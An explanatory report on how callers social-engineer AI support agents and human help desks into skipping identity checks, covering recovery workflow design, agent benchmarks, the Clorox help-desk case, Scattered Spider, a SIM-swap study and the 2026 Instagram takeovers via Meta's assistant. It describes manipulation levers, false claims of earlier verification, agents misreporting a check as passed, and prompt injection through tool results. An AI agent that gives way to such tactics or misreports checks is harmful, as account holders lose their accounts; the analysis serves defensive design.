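# Social engineering of AI support agents into skipping identity checks and workflow steps

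## Identity checks, ordered steps and how a caller gets past them

Social engineering means getting past a security control by deceiving or pressuring whoever operates it. Help desks and call centres have long been targets because their staff can reset passwords, change contact details and issue refunds for people they cannot see. Clorox, for instance, has accused its help-desk contractor of giving passwords to a caller in 2023 without checking who was calling. Companies now use AI systems for some of this work, letting them talk with customers and act on their accounts, and callers try much the same tactics on them.

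"Agent" can mean both a human call-centre worker and, in AI research, a piece of software. From here on, "operator" means a human help-desk or call-centre worker, and "agent" means a language model that talks with a customer and can act on accounts through tools.

Account recovery is an obvious place to attack either identity checks or ordered steps. IDPro, a professional body for people who work on digital identity, says users need it because they forget passwords, break or sell phones, and lose the email address that an account depends on. Because the procedure is meant for people who cannot pass the normal login, an impostor who cannot pass it either looks like a legitimate user.

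### One recovery procedure

Take a customer of an online shop who has forgotten their password and can no longer open the email address on the account, so that a reset link is useless to them. They contact support and ask for a different email address on the account. A sound procedure has six steps:

1. Identify the account.
2. Send a one-time code to the contact on file, here a phone number.
3. Compare the code that the caller reads back with the code that went out.
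4. State the exact change: this new email address will replace that old one.
5. Get an explicit yes.
6. Make the change.

The contact on file is an address or phone number that the company recorded for the account before the conversation began. Steps 2 and 3 form the identity check, which establishes that the person asking is the account holder. The steps and their required order make up the workflow.

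The order of the steps protects the account as much as the steps themselves. If the shop changes the email address first and then sends the code to "the address on the account", the code goes to whoever asked for the change. If it asks for consent before checking identity, the consent comes from someone it hasn't verified.

A matching code shows only that the caller can read messages sent to the phone on file, so a thief holding the phone would pass. An attacker without the phone is unlikely to guess the code, since three guesses at a random six-digit code succeed about three times in a million. That attacker has more reason to try to get the agent to skip the check, mark it as passed without a matching code, or send the code to a different phone.

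NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US standards agency's rules for logging in to government systems, describe a similar procedure. The code must have at least six random digits and go to a recovery address already on the account, and the system must limit wrong attempts. NIST also requires that the account holder be notified after every recovery and told how to dispute it. The notice comes too late to prevent a takeover, but it gives the real holder a chance to reverse one if it reaches an address that the attacker has not already replaced.

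### How an agent runs it

The company writes the agent's policy in plain language and places it in the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before the customer's first message. The model also receives a list of tools. At each turn it processes the policy, the conversation and any earlier tool results, then produces either a reply to the customer or a tool call, which is a request to run a function such as looking up an order or changing an email address. Ordinary code runs the function and adds the result to the text for the next turn.

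Some tools only look things up, while others alter data, money or access. A request to run one of the latter is an account-changing call, which research papers call "mutating". *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes this split in τ²-bench, a public test of agents on simulated airline, retail and telecom support. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) lists six account-changing calls in the airline part: booking, cancelling, three kinds of reservation change, and issuing a compensation certificate.

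In the recovery example, only step 6 clearly changes the account. Sending the code doesn't change the account, so a designer who guards only account-changing calls could easily leave it unguarded, even though the whole identity check depends on where the code goes.

An agent also depends on the customer for parts of the work. For example, only the customer can read the code off the phone. *PolicyGuide* notes that the telecom tasks in τ²-bench also require some actions that only the customer can perform.

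What tells the agent, at step 6, that steps 2 to 5 are behind it? The general name for that information is workflow state: the record of which steps are done, for which account and on what evidence. In the simplest design nobody keeps such a record separately. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, a test set at the support desk of a simulated bank, write the state of the world as

$$S = S_{\text{db}} \times S_{\text{history}}$$

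where the first part is the bank's database and the second is the full conversation. The agent has no direct view of the database and must infer its contents from tool outputs and the customer's messages. Unless a designer adds a field for it, "this caller passed the identity check" appears nowhere in the database. It exists in the history, as something to work out from what the parties wrote.

The caller writes part of the conversation history. Tool results come from the company's systems, and the model writes the agent's replies, though a caller can steer them. All of this reaches the model as one body of text. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) identifies a core difficulty, which is that agents tend to treat the policy and the user's requests as equally important. A tool result reporting a matched code is very different evidence from a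 caller's remark that the code matched earlier, but nothing in the simplest design forces the model to weigh them differently.

The software behind the tools may not catch the mistake either. The airline policy in τ²-bench states in two places that the booking system does not check certain rules, so the agent must. Kang and colleagues reviewed that policy by hand and found 43 requirements. Software can check 14 of them from the tool call alone, such as the limit of five passengers per reservation. The other 29, or 26 by their most cautious count, depend on the dialogue or an earlier lookup. Likewise, in the recovery example, the function that changes an email address receives an account number and a new address, which are the same whether or not a code was sent.

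Designers can instead have the system record the result of an identity check. Google Cloud offers a ready-made check for retail support lines that stores the caller's authentication level as a variable, which stays active for the rest of the session. A later step can then read that variable instead of interpreting the conversation.

### Three failures

An agent may skip a required step even when nobody is attacking it. For example, it might find the account, accept a plausible story and change the email address without sending a code. Kang and colleagues describe the ordinary case as one in which customer and agent are both honest, but the agent still fails to verify identity before a refund or to get a clear confirmation before a booking. They also point to runs that end in the correct result although the agent omitted a required lookup. Skipping an identity check with an honest customer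 is similar, because the right person still gets the right change. Nobody complains, so the gap stays open until a dishonest caller finds it.

An agent may also act as though a step had happened when it had not. The caller says they confirmed their identity earlier, or with somebody else, and the agent goes straight to step 4. In one of the tests by Kang and colleagues, simulated customers claimed to have completed the identity check and given their confirmation in an earlier exchange that never took place. The agent can also create the false record itself, by saying that a code matches when no tool has compared it. Stating the rule more firmly doesn't address this problem, because the agent is already applying the rule but has the facts wrong.

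The hardest failure to spot in a transcript is one where the agent completes every step but uses the wrong information. The caller supplies a new address, the agent sends the code there, the caller reads it back, the codes match, and the caller says yes. All six steps appear in order, but the check has shown only that the caller can read mail sent to the address they supplied. A similar failure lay behind the Instagram takeovers of 2026. *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that attackers got through two-factor authentication by having Meta's support bot change the email address. *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen* (Fadilpašić, 2026) put the count at more than 20,000 accounts.

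*Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026), which deals with AI-assisted fraud against people, states the old rule against this: verification must start from a contact method stored beforehand and confirmed independently, never from a number or link that came up in the interaction. Google Cloud's component likewise sends codes only to a phone number or email address that the customer registered earlier.

The mistake is easy to make because sending a code to a new address is sometimes correct. NIST requires it before a new recovery address counts. But the code confirms only that the address works and that its owner can read messages sent there, not who is asking for the change.

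A completed step can be for the wrong account as well as the wrong address. For example, a caller might honestly pass the identity check on their own account and then ask for a change to somebody else's. The conversation would contain a real code, match and confirmation, even though the caller was never verified for the second account. The workflow state therefore has to record which account each step was for.

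### The caller's levers

Callers bring these failures about with a fairly small set of levers, most of them familiar from fraud against people.

- Claimed authority: the caller speaks as a manager, an official or a technician, someone entitled to an exception. Even if the claim were true it would bear on permission, and the identity check would still be undone.
- Urgency, which makes the remaining steps look like the cause of some imminent harm.
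- Sympathy. Nakash and colleagues include among their test attacks one that escalates emotional appeals as the conversation goes on.
- Claimed earlier approval. A supervisor has already agreed, or a previous conversation already covered the check. This lever goes straight for the false record, because the simplest design gives the agent nothing to look the claim up in.
- Small commitments that grow, which researchers call "foot-in-the-door". The caller starts with requests that an agent can properly grant and moves by degrees to one it should refuse, so that no single step seems large.
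- Repeated attempts, either by pressing the same request after a refusal or by starting a fresh conversation.
- A change of channel: the caller asks to receive the code somewhere else, offers another kind of proof, or moves from chat to phone in the hope of an easier check.

If each attempt to get past a check succeeds independently with probability $p$, at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. An agent that resists 95% of attempts therefore has about a 64% chance of failing at least once in 20 attempts. Limits on wrong codes do not prevent this, because a caller who talks the agent out of sending a code never enters a wrong one. Nakash and colleagues found that persistence often worked within a single conversation too. An attacker could succeed with a false premise that the agent had at first rejected by bringing it back later in a subtler form.

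A caller can get past an identity check by switching to another channel if the check there is weaker. Such alternatives usually exist for good reasons. When someone calls from an unregistered number, Google Cloud's component asks security questions instead of using a code, and an impostor may have gathered the answers in advance.

These tactics do not require a model to feel hurried or sympathetic. *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) defines the attack as deliberately deceptive or misleading influence intended to exploit how an AI recipient responds to cues of credibility, authority or obligation, and to steer it away from authorised objectives. Because the definition depends on the sender's intent, it includes failed attempts, which the paper distinguishes from successful redirections. The framework does not assume that the recipient has a human psychology.

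Agents sometimes recognise the signs of social engineering. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a case in which two agents rejected a deceptive email, and one of them cited its urgency, its appeal to authority and its request to distrust established contacts. When the tester offered other forms of proof, an agent replied, "You're offering authentication methods you control." The same objection rightly applies to a code sent to a caller's own address. However, the agents' own identity checks ran on the same platforms that an attacker might have compromised, and they often had no trusted third party to ask.

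### The attacker is in the conversation

In these attacks, the attacker is the person talking to the agent and wants it to do something specific. Nakash and colleagues count an attack as successful only when the agent carries out the forbidden action the attacker wanted. If the agent gets confused and does nothing, it has failed its task, but the attack still counts as unsuccessful.

Such a caller may be an impostor trying to get into somebody else's account, as in the recovery example, or a genuine customer seeking a refund that the policy forbids. The identity check stops only the impostor. Other steps have to prevent the forbidden refund, such as looking up whether the customer bought the insurance they mention. Boots draws a related distinction between identity, evidence and permission. A sender can supply an accurate report and still request an action that nobody authorised.

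Indirect prompt injection is a different attack, in which the attacker plants instructions in a document, web page or database entry that an agent later reads. Kang and colleagues test it separately from false claims by the simulated customer, by inserting text into the results of two lookup tools. The practical difference is where the attacker can write. A caller writes customer messages, which a carefully designed agent can treat as unproven claims, but planted text arrives in the tool results that the agent would use to check those claims.

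The boundary is not absolute, because an agent's lookup tool may return text that a caller once typed into a profile field. Kang and colleagues name account registration as one way to enter such text. The caller may also be software, and Boots mainly covers AI agents that write misleading messages to other agents. Software acting as a customer can still write only what a customer can write, but it can start new conversations far more often.

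## Case records from human help desks and call centres

### Clorox v. Cognizant

Clorox, the American maker of bleach and other household goods, sued its IT contractor Cognizant in July 2025 in the Superior Court of Alameda County, California. Since 2013, Cognizant had run the service desk that Clorox employees called about forgotten passwords, according to TechRadar's *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach*. Clorox alleges that on 11 August 2023 Cognizant's operators repeatedly gave an intruder working logins to Clorox's network without checking who was calling. No court has ruled on this allegation. Almost everything public about the calls comes from Clorox's complaint, parts of which are blacked out.

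Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025) describes the password reset procedure that Clorox says was in force. Operators had to send anyone who wanted a new password to MyID, a tool that let employees verify their identity and reset the password themselves. If MyID was unavailable, the operator had to ask for the employee's MyID username and manager's name before resetting the password. The operator then had to email both the employee and the manager to confirm the reset.

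According to The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack*, Clorox says the MyID rule dates from January 2023 and that its service desk manager met Cognizant's team managers weekly to go over the rules. Clorox alleges that the operator followed neither the new procedure nor the older one.

The Record also gives the alleged sequence of calls. The intruder, posing as someone the complaint calls Employee 1, asked for a new password for Okta, a service that manages staff logins. The operator asked the caller to connect to the company's virtual private network first. The caller had no password for that either, so the operator reset both. The caller then reported trouble with Microsoft multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires proof of identity beyond a password, such as a code on a phone. The operator reset that too.

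The intruder called a second time to have the same MFA reset again, and a third time to have the Okta credentials reset. The intruder also got the desk to change the phone number that received Employee 1's text-message codes. The intruder used these logins to explore the network, chose a second employee, who worked in IT security, and called twice more to have that person's MFA reset. The second account had privileged access. Clorox says it discovered the intrusion after three hours but still had to take its systems offline and pause manufacturing. CPO Magazine reports that the calls were spread over two days, while The Record reports that the three calls about Employee 1 happened on the same day.

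If the complaint is accurate, the operators skipped the identity check every time. MFA should stop an intruder who has only a stolen password, but the same desk could reset both the password and MFA, so both protections depended on one operator's decision. The change of phone number could have done more lasting harm than the resets, because it replaced the contact on file. Any code later texted to Employee 1 as an identity check would have gone to the intruder, and even an operator who followed every step correctly would have had no way to notice.

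The written procedure might not have stopped a determined caller. Colleagues know an employee's username and manager's name, so giving them doesn't prove the caller's identity. The operator was also supposed to email confirmations to the employee and the manager, but the reset might have just given the intruder access to the employee's mailbox. The manager's email was more likely to expose an intrusion. Clorox says the operator sent neither email.

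Clorox's complaint includes three partial transcripts, according to Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking*. In the most quoted passage, the caller mentions having no password, and the operator answers, "So let me provide the password to you OK?" CPO Magazine reports that the operator offered to wait on the line while the caller tried the new password. The caller applies almost no pressure in this exchange, describing an ordinary help-desk problem without claiming high rank or an emergency.

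Maxie Reynolds, a social-engineering specialist who is not involved in the case, told Reuters that if asking was all it took, this was negligence, not social engineering. Reynolds added that a fair judgment would need the full transcripts. They matter because Clorox chose the excerpts, although it also says that the operator never verified Employee 1's identity in any of the calls.

Clorox puts its losses at $380 million, including $49 million spent repairing the damage. Most of the rest was business lost while it could not ship products. It reported 6% lower sales volume in the six months after the attack, and later said it had recovered $100 million from insurers. Clorox also accuses Cognizant of making the clean-up worse by failing to deactivate certain accounts and restore data properly, so Clorox itself does not attribute the full $380 million to the skipped checks alone.

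Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for "a narrow scope of help desk services", which it "reasonably performed", and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. Its spokesman Jeff DeMarrais, quoted in CRN's *Clorox Sues Cognizant For Allegedly Providing Network Credentials Without Authentication*, also called Clorox's internal security system inept. Cognizant did not say in the statement that any operator had verified the caller. But its reply raises a reasonable question about Clorox's own defences, since a few phone calls were enough to bring an intruder within reach of systems the whole company depended on.

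The suit alleged breach of contract, breach of the duty of good faith, gross negligence and intentional misrepresentation. *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a judge dismissed the misrepresentation claim but let most of the case proceed. The ruling did not establish what happened on the calls. According to Computer Weekly's *Scattered Spider victim Clorox sues helpdesk provider*, Clorox had claimed that Cognizant intentionally misled it into believing that operators were trained on its procedures. Clorox says it was repeatedly assured that the desk was following the rules, and that the attack showed otherwise.

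### Scattered Spider, the casinos and the retailers

Press reports linked the Clorox attack to Scattered Spider, a criminal group known for impersonating employees and IT staff, but SecurityWeek's *Clorox Sues Cognizant for $380 Million Over 2023 Hack* notes that nobody has confirmed the link. The group has been active since at least 2022. According to the *Scattered Spider* (2023) entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, its early targets included telecommunications companies and business process outsourcing firms, which run services such as support desks for other companies.

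The fullest official description is *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory that the FBI and CISA wrote with their Canadian, Australian and British counterparts and updated in July 2025. It draws on FBI investigations up to June 2025. The agencies describe a campaign that often runs over several calls. The attackers first call to find out what steps a help desk requires for a password reset. They then call employees and help desks to collect the information about one particular employee that they need to pass those steps. After that, an attacker calls as that employee and asks for the reset, or for a transfer of MFA to a new device. The attackers also use personal details from social media, commercial databases and leaks.

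An operator can ask a caller prepared in this way every question on the list, hear correct answers and reset the password for an impostor. This is the failure in which every step is carried out but relies on the wrong evidence. Clorox's fallback questions would have been vulnerable to it. MITRE ATT&CK also records a campaign in which the group searched victims' internal files for help-desk instructions and guides for new employees, which could help it prepare later calls.

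MITRE ATT&CK also lists cases in which the group deleted or redirected emails warning users of suspicious activity on their accounts. This is one reason to copy a manager on such emails.

In September 2023 intruders hit two American casino companies, Caesars Entertainment and MGM Resorts. Caesars told the US securities regulator that the intrusion began with social engineering of an outsourced IT support vendor. The attackers took customer data that included driver's licence numbers, demanded $30 million and settled for $15 million, according to Daily Security Review's *How to Defend Your Organization Against Scattered Spider’s Service Desk Attacks*. MGM put the cost of its attack at about $100 million. The familiar claim that a short call to MGM's help desk was enough comes from a social-media post by vx-underground, an online malware archive, not from MGM. Caesars' account is more reliable,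 but it leaves out whether the vendor's staff skipped a check or accepted correct answers from an impostor.

Records of the British attacks of 2025 have the same gap. Marks & Spencer lost contactless payments in April and then shut down online sales. In May it told customers to change their passwords after a ransomware attack in which intruders stole data. Co-op shut down some IT systems on 30 April and later revealed that the attackers had obtained the personal data of all 6.5 million members. Harrods confirmed an attack on 1 May. Police made four arrests in July.

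According to Daily Security Review, the Marks & Spencer intruders impersonated an employee and got IT support to reset a password. The article gives no transcript or procedure, so it doesn't show whether the operator skipped the identity check, believed that someone else had done it, or accepted answers that the attackers had collected. The distinction matters because retraining might help an operator who forgets to ask questions, but it will do little where the answers are easy to find.

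### What the records leave out

These cases came to light because the attacks succeeded and did enormous damage. Refusing a suspicious caller rarely leads to a lawsuit, stock-market filing or news report, so people outside the company can't count the failed attempts or calculate a success rate from these cases. A help desk that stopped 99 of 100 impostors could look as bad in the press as one that stopped none.

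Successful attacks can stay hidden too. Marks & Spencer's chairman, Archie Norman, argued in July 2025 that the British government should extend mandatory reporting of ransomware attacks to businesses. Victims have reasons to say little, and those that do speak often have money at stake. Clorox is seeking $380 million from Cognizant, so both companies have an interest in how the calls are portrayed.

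The advisory by the FBI and CISA is less partisan and covers many intrusions, but it lists methods and doesn't report how often a staged series of calls works. To measure that rate, someone has to place test calls and count the refusals as well as the successes.

### A field test at five phone carriers

In *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps*, Lee, Kaiser and colleagues at Princeton University (2020) tested how easily a caller could take over somebody else's phone number through a mobile phone carrier. In a SIM swap, the carrier moves a number to a different SIM card, the chip that connects a phone to the network. Customers need this when they lose a phone. An attacker who obtains a SIM swap receives the victim's calls and texts, including one-time codes.

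The researchers opened 50 prepaid accounts, ten with each of five US carriers. Research assistants then called customer service and asked to move each number to a new SIM card. They played an attacker who knew the victim's name and phone number but not the account PIN. When an operator asked for the PIN or personal details, they gave a wrong answer or claimed not to remember. They answered correctly only when an attacker could plausibly have learned the answer or made it true.

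| Carrier | Swaps granted in ten attempts | Main reason the caller got through |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 10 | Passed a weak check after failing stronger ones |
| T-Mobile | 10 | Passed a weak check after failing stronger ones |
| Verizon | 10 | Passed a weak check after failing stronger ones |
| TracFone | 6 | Operator granted the swap with no check passed |
| US Mobile | 3 | Operator granted the swap with no check passed |

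The callers gained control of 39 of the 50 numbers. At the three largest carriers, the main weakness was the procedure itself. A caller who failed the PIN could go on to an easier question, sometimes about recent payments or recently dialled numbers. An outsider can add credit to a stranger's prepaid account or get the stranger to dial a particular number, so knowing these details doesn't prove who is calling. At Verizon, a caller who had failed every earlier question could still pass by giving two recently dialled numbers, so operators could follow their instructions and still give an impostor control of a customer's number.

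TracFone and US Mobile asked only questions that the simulated attacker could not answer correctly. They still granted nine SIM swaps, all because operators waived the check altogether. Strict questions seemed to help, since these two carriers were the only ones to refuse any requests. Some operators gave away account information before the caller had passed any check. One at AT&T let the caller guess a date and indicated whether the guesses were getting closer.

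Ten calls per carrier is a small sample. A carrier that granted only 74% of such requests would still grant ten in a row about one time in twenty. The results for TracFone and US Mobile are too close to rank the two with confidence. Even the lowest rate in the table, 30% per call, offers limited protection against repeated attempts, since an attacker who made five independent calls would succeed at least once about 83% of the time.

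The test covered only prepaid accounts, and the researchers found tentative signs that some accounts billed monthly had stronger checks. The callers had no inside information and did not use leaked databases, so a better-prepared attacker could have done better. The study also did not measure how many genuine customers a stricter procedure would have turned away. It is still the closest thing to an experiment on operators, because the researchers knew the truth about every call and recorded both failures and successes.

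The researchers reported their findings to the carriers in July 2019. In January 2020, T-Mobile told them it had stopped using call records to authenticate customers. In November 2023, the US Federal Communications Commission adopted rules requiring secure authentication before a SIM change. The researchers did not repeat the 50 calls after T-Mobile's change, so their study does not measure how much it helped.

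### What the desks changed

The best-known remedy is to hang up and call back on the number on file. Like sending a one-time code to a contact on file, this works because the caller doesn't choose where the call or code goes. Knowing the manager's name, the username and the employee's date of birth doesn't help an impostor who lacks access to the employee's phone.

Daily Security Review's *Scattered Spider* warns that SIM swapping can defeat a call-back and that deepfake video can fool a visual identity check, but it offers no data on how often either happens. The Princeton test provides some data on SIM swapping. In 2019, a prepaid carrier might well have moved a customer's number for a stranger, so a company's call-back could have reached the attacker. The FBI and CISA confirm that Scattered Spider has persuaded carriers to do this. An attacker can also change the number on file through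 an earlier call to the company's own help desk, as Clorox alleges happened with Employee 1. A call-back is therefore safer if a recent change to the number triggers a different check, or at least a waiting period.

There is good evidence that checks tied to a device work better than questions, although it comes from automated logins rather than telephone desks. Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, studied more than 350,000 real attempts to hijack Google accounts. Challenges that relied on the user's device blocked over 94% of the attempts that began with phishing, where an attacker tricks someone into revealing a password. Some knowledge-based challenges blocked as few as 10%. An operator who can be talked out of a call-back would do worse than Google's software, which applies its challenge every time. But the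 gap between device-based and knowledge-based challenges is so wide that it probably carries over to help desks in some form.

In the same study, 52% of honest users who met a challenge failed to sign in at first, though 97% got into their accounts within a short time. On a help desk, each of those failures would mean a frustrated employee on the phone, and an operator with a queue of such callers would have a strong reason to make an exception.

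Manager approval requires a second person to agree to the change before the operator makes it. This is much stronger than Clorox's fallback rule, which required only that the caller know the manager's name. An impostor can look up a name, but would have to deceive or impersonate the manager to get approval. The protection depends on the manager checking something independently. A manager who approves because the operator reports that the caller has passed will repeat any mistake the operator made. No one appears to have published data on how often a second approver catches an impostor.

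Companies can also move resets from the help desk to a self-service tool, so that attackers can't obtain them from operators. Clorox had adopted this policy seven months before the attack, but by its own account operators could still reset passwords and MFA themselves, and did. The policy only worked if operators followed the rule to send callers to MyID, the self-service tool. Removing the operators' ability to perform resets would have been more difficult, because some employees will always be unable to use the tool. Someone must still handle resets for those employees, and attackers will claim to be among them.

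Help desk software can prevent skipped checks by blocking the operator from opening the account or pressing the reset button until the system has recorded a successful check. The Federal Communications Commission's 2023 rules similarly require carriers to prevent staff who take incoming calls from seeing a customer's protected account information until the customer has been authenticated. This restriction would have stopped the disclosures that the Princeton callers heard. Designers have since applied a similar idea to AI agents under the name "external state".

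Such a lock is weak if the operator can open it by ticking a box marked "identity verified". A persuasive caller then only has to get the operator to tick the box, which leaves the company with a false record that looks like proof. It is safer for the software to send the code to the contact on file and check the reply itself, so that the result doesn't depend on what the operator believes. This kind of lock would have prevented the alleged first reset at Clorox, provided the intruder did not already have Employee 1's phone, but it could not have corrected a contact record that an operator had changed earlier.

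In an interview with Security Boulevard about the Clorox case, Rom Carmel argued that companies should also limit what any one account can reach, and grant powerful access only for the short periods when someone needs it. Carmel's company, Apono, sells access-control software and could benefit from this advice, but the alleged course of the attack supports it. The intruder had to move from Employee 1's account to that of a colleague with greater privileges, and could do so because the help desk was able to reset the second account's MFA. A company could reasonably let a help desk restore an ordinary employee's email but require an administrator to appear in person to regain access.

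## Attacks on deployed AI support agents

### What Meta's assistant could do

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, faced complaints about account recovery well before it gave an AI agent part of the job. In *Class Action Complaint* (2024), users suing the company alleged that layoffs in late 2022 and early 2023 had cut its support team so deeply that people who lost accounts to hackers got no help. In December 2025, Meta began testing an AI support assistant on Facebook for tasks such as recovering accounts and changing settings. In its announcement, *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), Meta also credited AI with making recovery easier and reported that American and Canadian users who tried to recover hacked accounts had succeeded over 30% more often that year.

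Meta launched the assistant more widely on 19 March 2026. Meta (2026) promised that it would resolve account problems "from start to finish" and typically reply in under five seconds. It could reset passwords and update profile settings at the user's request. Meta's product page, *Customer support*, also lists changing contact information and helping users regain access to an account. Both pages describe these actions as available on Facebook and coming later to Instagram.

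However, Meta had also started offering the assistant to people who could not log in to Facebook or Instagram, beginning with selected cases in the US and Canada. Serving these users was riskier because, unlike a logged-in user who asks for a new email address, they had not passed a login check. The identity check in the recovery procedure was the only one they faced.

### The Instagram takeovers

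According to the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), the breach began on 17 April 2026 and Meta discovered it on 31 May. By then, instructions for the attack were circulating on Telegram. Krebs on Security (2026) described a video in which an attacker started a password reset for someone else's Instagram account, opened a chat with the assistant and asked it to link a new email address. The assistant sent that address a one-time code that let the attacker choose a new password.

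The attacker in the video also seems to have faked a location near the account holder's home. Meta had said in December that its systems were getting better at recognising users' familiar locations. It has not said whether location affected these resets, but a location that an attacker can fake is poor evidence of identity.

Some of the attackers wanted attention. Over the last weekend of May, pro-Iranian images and messages appeared on the Instagram accounts of the Obama White House and of John Bentivegna, the US Space Force's chief master sergeant. Others wanted short usernames from Instagram's early days, which sell for thousands of dollars. The people behind the video boasted of taking several, together worth over half a million dollars at resale. According to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*, Meta confirmed that someone had hacked the Obama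 account but disputed that they had used this method. The Obama hack, the most famous example, may therefore have been carried out another way.

Maine's listing reports 20,225 people affected. Meta explained its counting method in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general about 37 users there. It counted users whose passwords were reset through the tool, who did not have two-factor authentication, and whose accounts an outsider had probably entered. Meta called this count an upper bound because some of the logins may have come from the accounts' real owners. SecurityWeek reports the same caveat for the full 20,225.

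Meta might struggle to tell owners from thieves because an owner who had lost access to an old mailbox and supplied a new address would leave much the same record as a thief. Both records would show an unfamiliar address followed by a reset and a login, and the flow collected nothing else that would distinguish them.

The 20,225 takeovers averaged about 460 a day over the 44 days, though the daily number probably rose sharply once the instructions spread. The total shows how much damage one flaw can do, but to calculate a failure rate, readers would need Meta to publish how many recovery requests the assistant handled and how many attempts to use a stranger's address it rejected.

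Reports disagree about when the attacks started and stopped. Tangermann, citing Telegram messages reviewed by 404 Media, wrote that the flaw had existed for several months, which would put its origin near the March launch or earlier. Meta's date of 17 April is better evidence of when the takeovers began because it comes from a filing with a state regulator, but the flaw could have existed before anyone exploited it.

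Meta says it disabled the tool and cancelled the outstanding reset links on 31 May, the day it discovered the attacks. Its spokesman Andy Stone said on 1 June that the company had fixed the problem. The next day more users reported losing their accounts, and members of the Telegram channels insisted that the method still worked. These claims don't prove that the attacks continued. Some users may have only just noticed an earlier takeover, and Meta was locking affected accounts behind a security checkpoint, which an owner could mistake for a hack. People with stolen usernames to sell also had a reason to say the method still worked.

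Two-factor authentication almost certainly stopped this attack. The people who released the video said that their method failed on every account that had it, and Meta likewise says that an attacker with a new password could log in only if the owner had not turned it on. The attackers had no obvious reason to understate their success, so their agreement with Meta is strong evidence. Their account also fits how the feature works, since Instagram's second factor is a code from the user's phone or an authenticator app, and control of a new email address provides neither. Tangermann, who wrote that changing the email address let attackers complete two-factor authentication, may have confused the one-time code sent during the reset with the second factor.

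Clorox says its help desk reset both the password and the second factor for an intruder. Instagram's second factor still blocked attackers because this recovery route replaced only the password. Some users lose their phones and need two-factor authentication turned off to get back in, but an assistant able to do that would have removed this protection too.

### The dispute over the cause

The first press report was 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, and most later coverage followed its explanation. The Next Web wrote that the assistant linked the attacker's address without asking for proof of ownership. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the telecoms company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that AI bots are as eager to help as human support staff and as vulnerable to persuasion and trickery.

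Meta gave a different explanation in its letter. It wrote that the tool "functioned as intended", but that a bug in "a separate code path" kept the system from properly checking whether the address supplied by the requester matched the one on the account. The system therefore sent reset links to unfamiliar addresses it should have rejected. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, quoted this passage but still described the chatbot as having been tricked.

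The press and Meta also describe the assistant's actions differently. In the press version, the assistant linked a new email address to the account, which required a call that changes the account. Meta mentions only that a reset link was sent to an address that did not belong to the account. A guard covering only calls that change the account would have missed this. In both versions, anyone who could read the attacker's mailbox could take over the account.

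In both versions, the identity check also used the wrong information, because the code or link went to the attacker's own address. The attackers did not need to convince the assistant that an earlier check had taken place. One could also call this a skipped step, if comparing the supplied address with the contact on file counts as a step. Either way, the fix is to compare the addresses before sending anything.

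The attack used very little persuasion. The message that 404 Media quotes from one video is a short, polite request to link an address, with no claim of rank, emergency or earlier approval. An owner who had lost access to an old mailbox could have typed almost the same thing, and the assistant was meant to help locked-out owners.

For this reason, training the model to resist manipulation would probably have changed little. If it had refused nine in ten of these requests, and each attempt were independent, an attacker would have needed ten conversations per account on average, with an assistant that usually replied within five seconds. The model would also have turned away about nine in ten owners who made the same request, because their wording was no different from a thief's.

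A more careful model could have helped if it had access to the address on file and was supposed to compare it with the one in the request. Meta has not published the assistant's instructions or said what account data the assistant received. The press is right to treat this as a failure of the AI if the model was supposed to make the comparison. But Meta implied in its letter that ordinary code was supposed to do so, in which case the model passed along a request that the next piece of software should have refused.

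Meta's explanation, that a bug was to blame, fits the evidence better than persuasion does. Meta does have an interest in saying so, because it is promoting AI support to the public and a bug sounds easier to fix than a model that can be talked into skipping checks. But strangers succeeded by copying a plain request from a video, as one would expect if the system accepted any address. An attack that relied on persuasion would probably have needed more varied wording and failed more often. The assistant's logs could settle the question. If the cause was a missing address check, requests with unfamiliar addresses should have succeeded at about the same rate regardless of wording.

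"Functioned as intended" is a generous description, even on Meta's account. The company let people use the agent without logging in, and connected it to a function that would send a reset link to any address it received. Meta should have tested that combination with an address that did not belong to the account. Even if the agent made no error of judgement, it was part of the attack because it gave the public a way to reach the faulty code.

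The Next Web also argued that human support staff would have checked the caller's identity as a matter of course. Human help desks' record doesn't justify that confidence, given what Clorox alleges and how often phone carriers' operators waived their checks for the Princeton researchers. An operator using the same faulty recovery software could also have entered the caller's address, seen the system accept it, and reasonably assumed that the system had checked it.

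Meta has promised that before it relaunches the tool, it will make the system check an address against existing account information before starting any reset. It is also reviewing similar recovery procedures on its other platforms. A rule in code between the agent and the function that sends the reset link would have the same effect. A stricter design would let the agent choose only among the contacts on file, not supply an address itself.

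### The people who cannot use the contact on file

That repair doesn't help owners who really have lost their old email address. They need another way to prove their identity, such as the optional selfie video Meta mentioned in its December 2025 announcement. If the alternative is too demanding, honest users stay locked out. During the attacks, people who had lost their accounts told 404 Media that they could find no way to reach a human about the problem.

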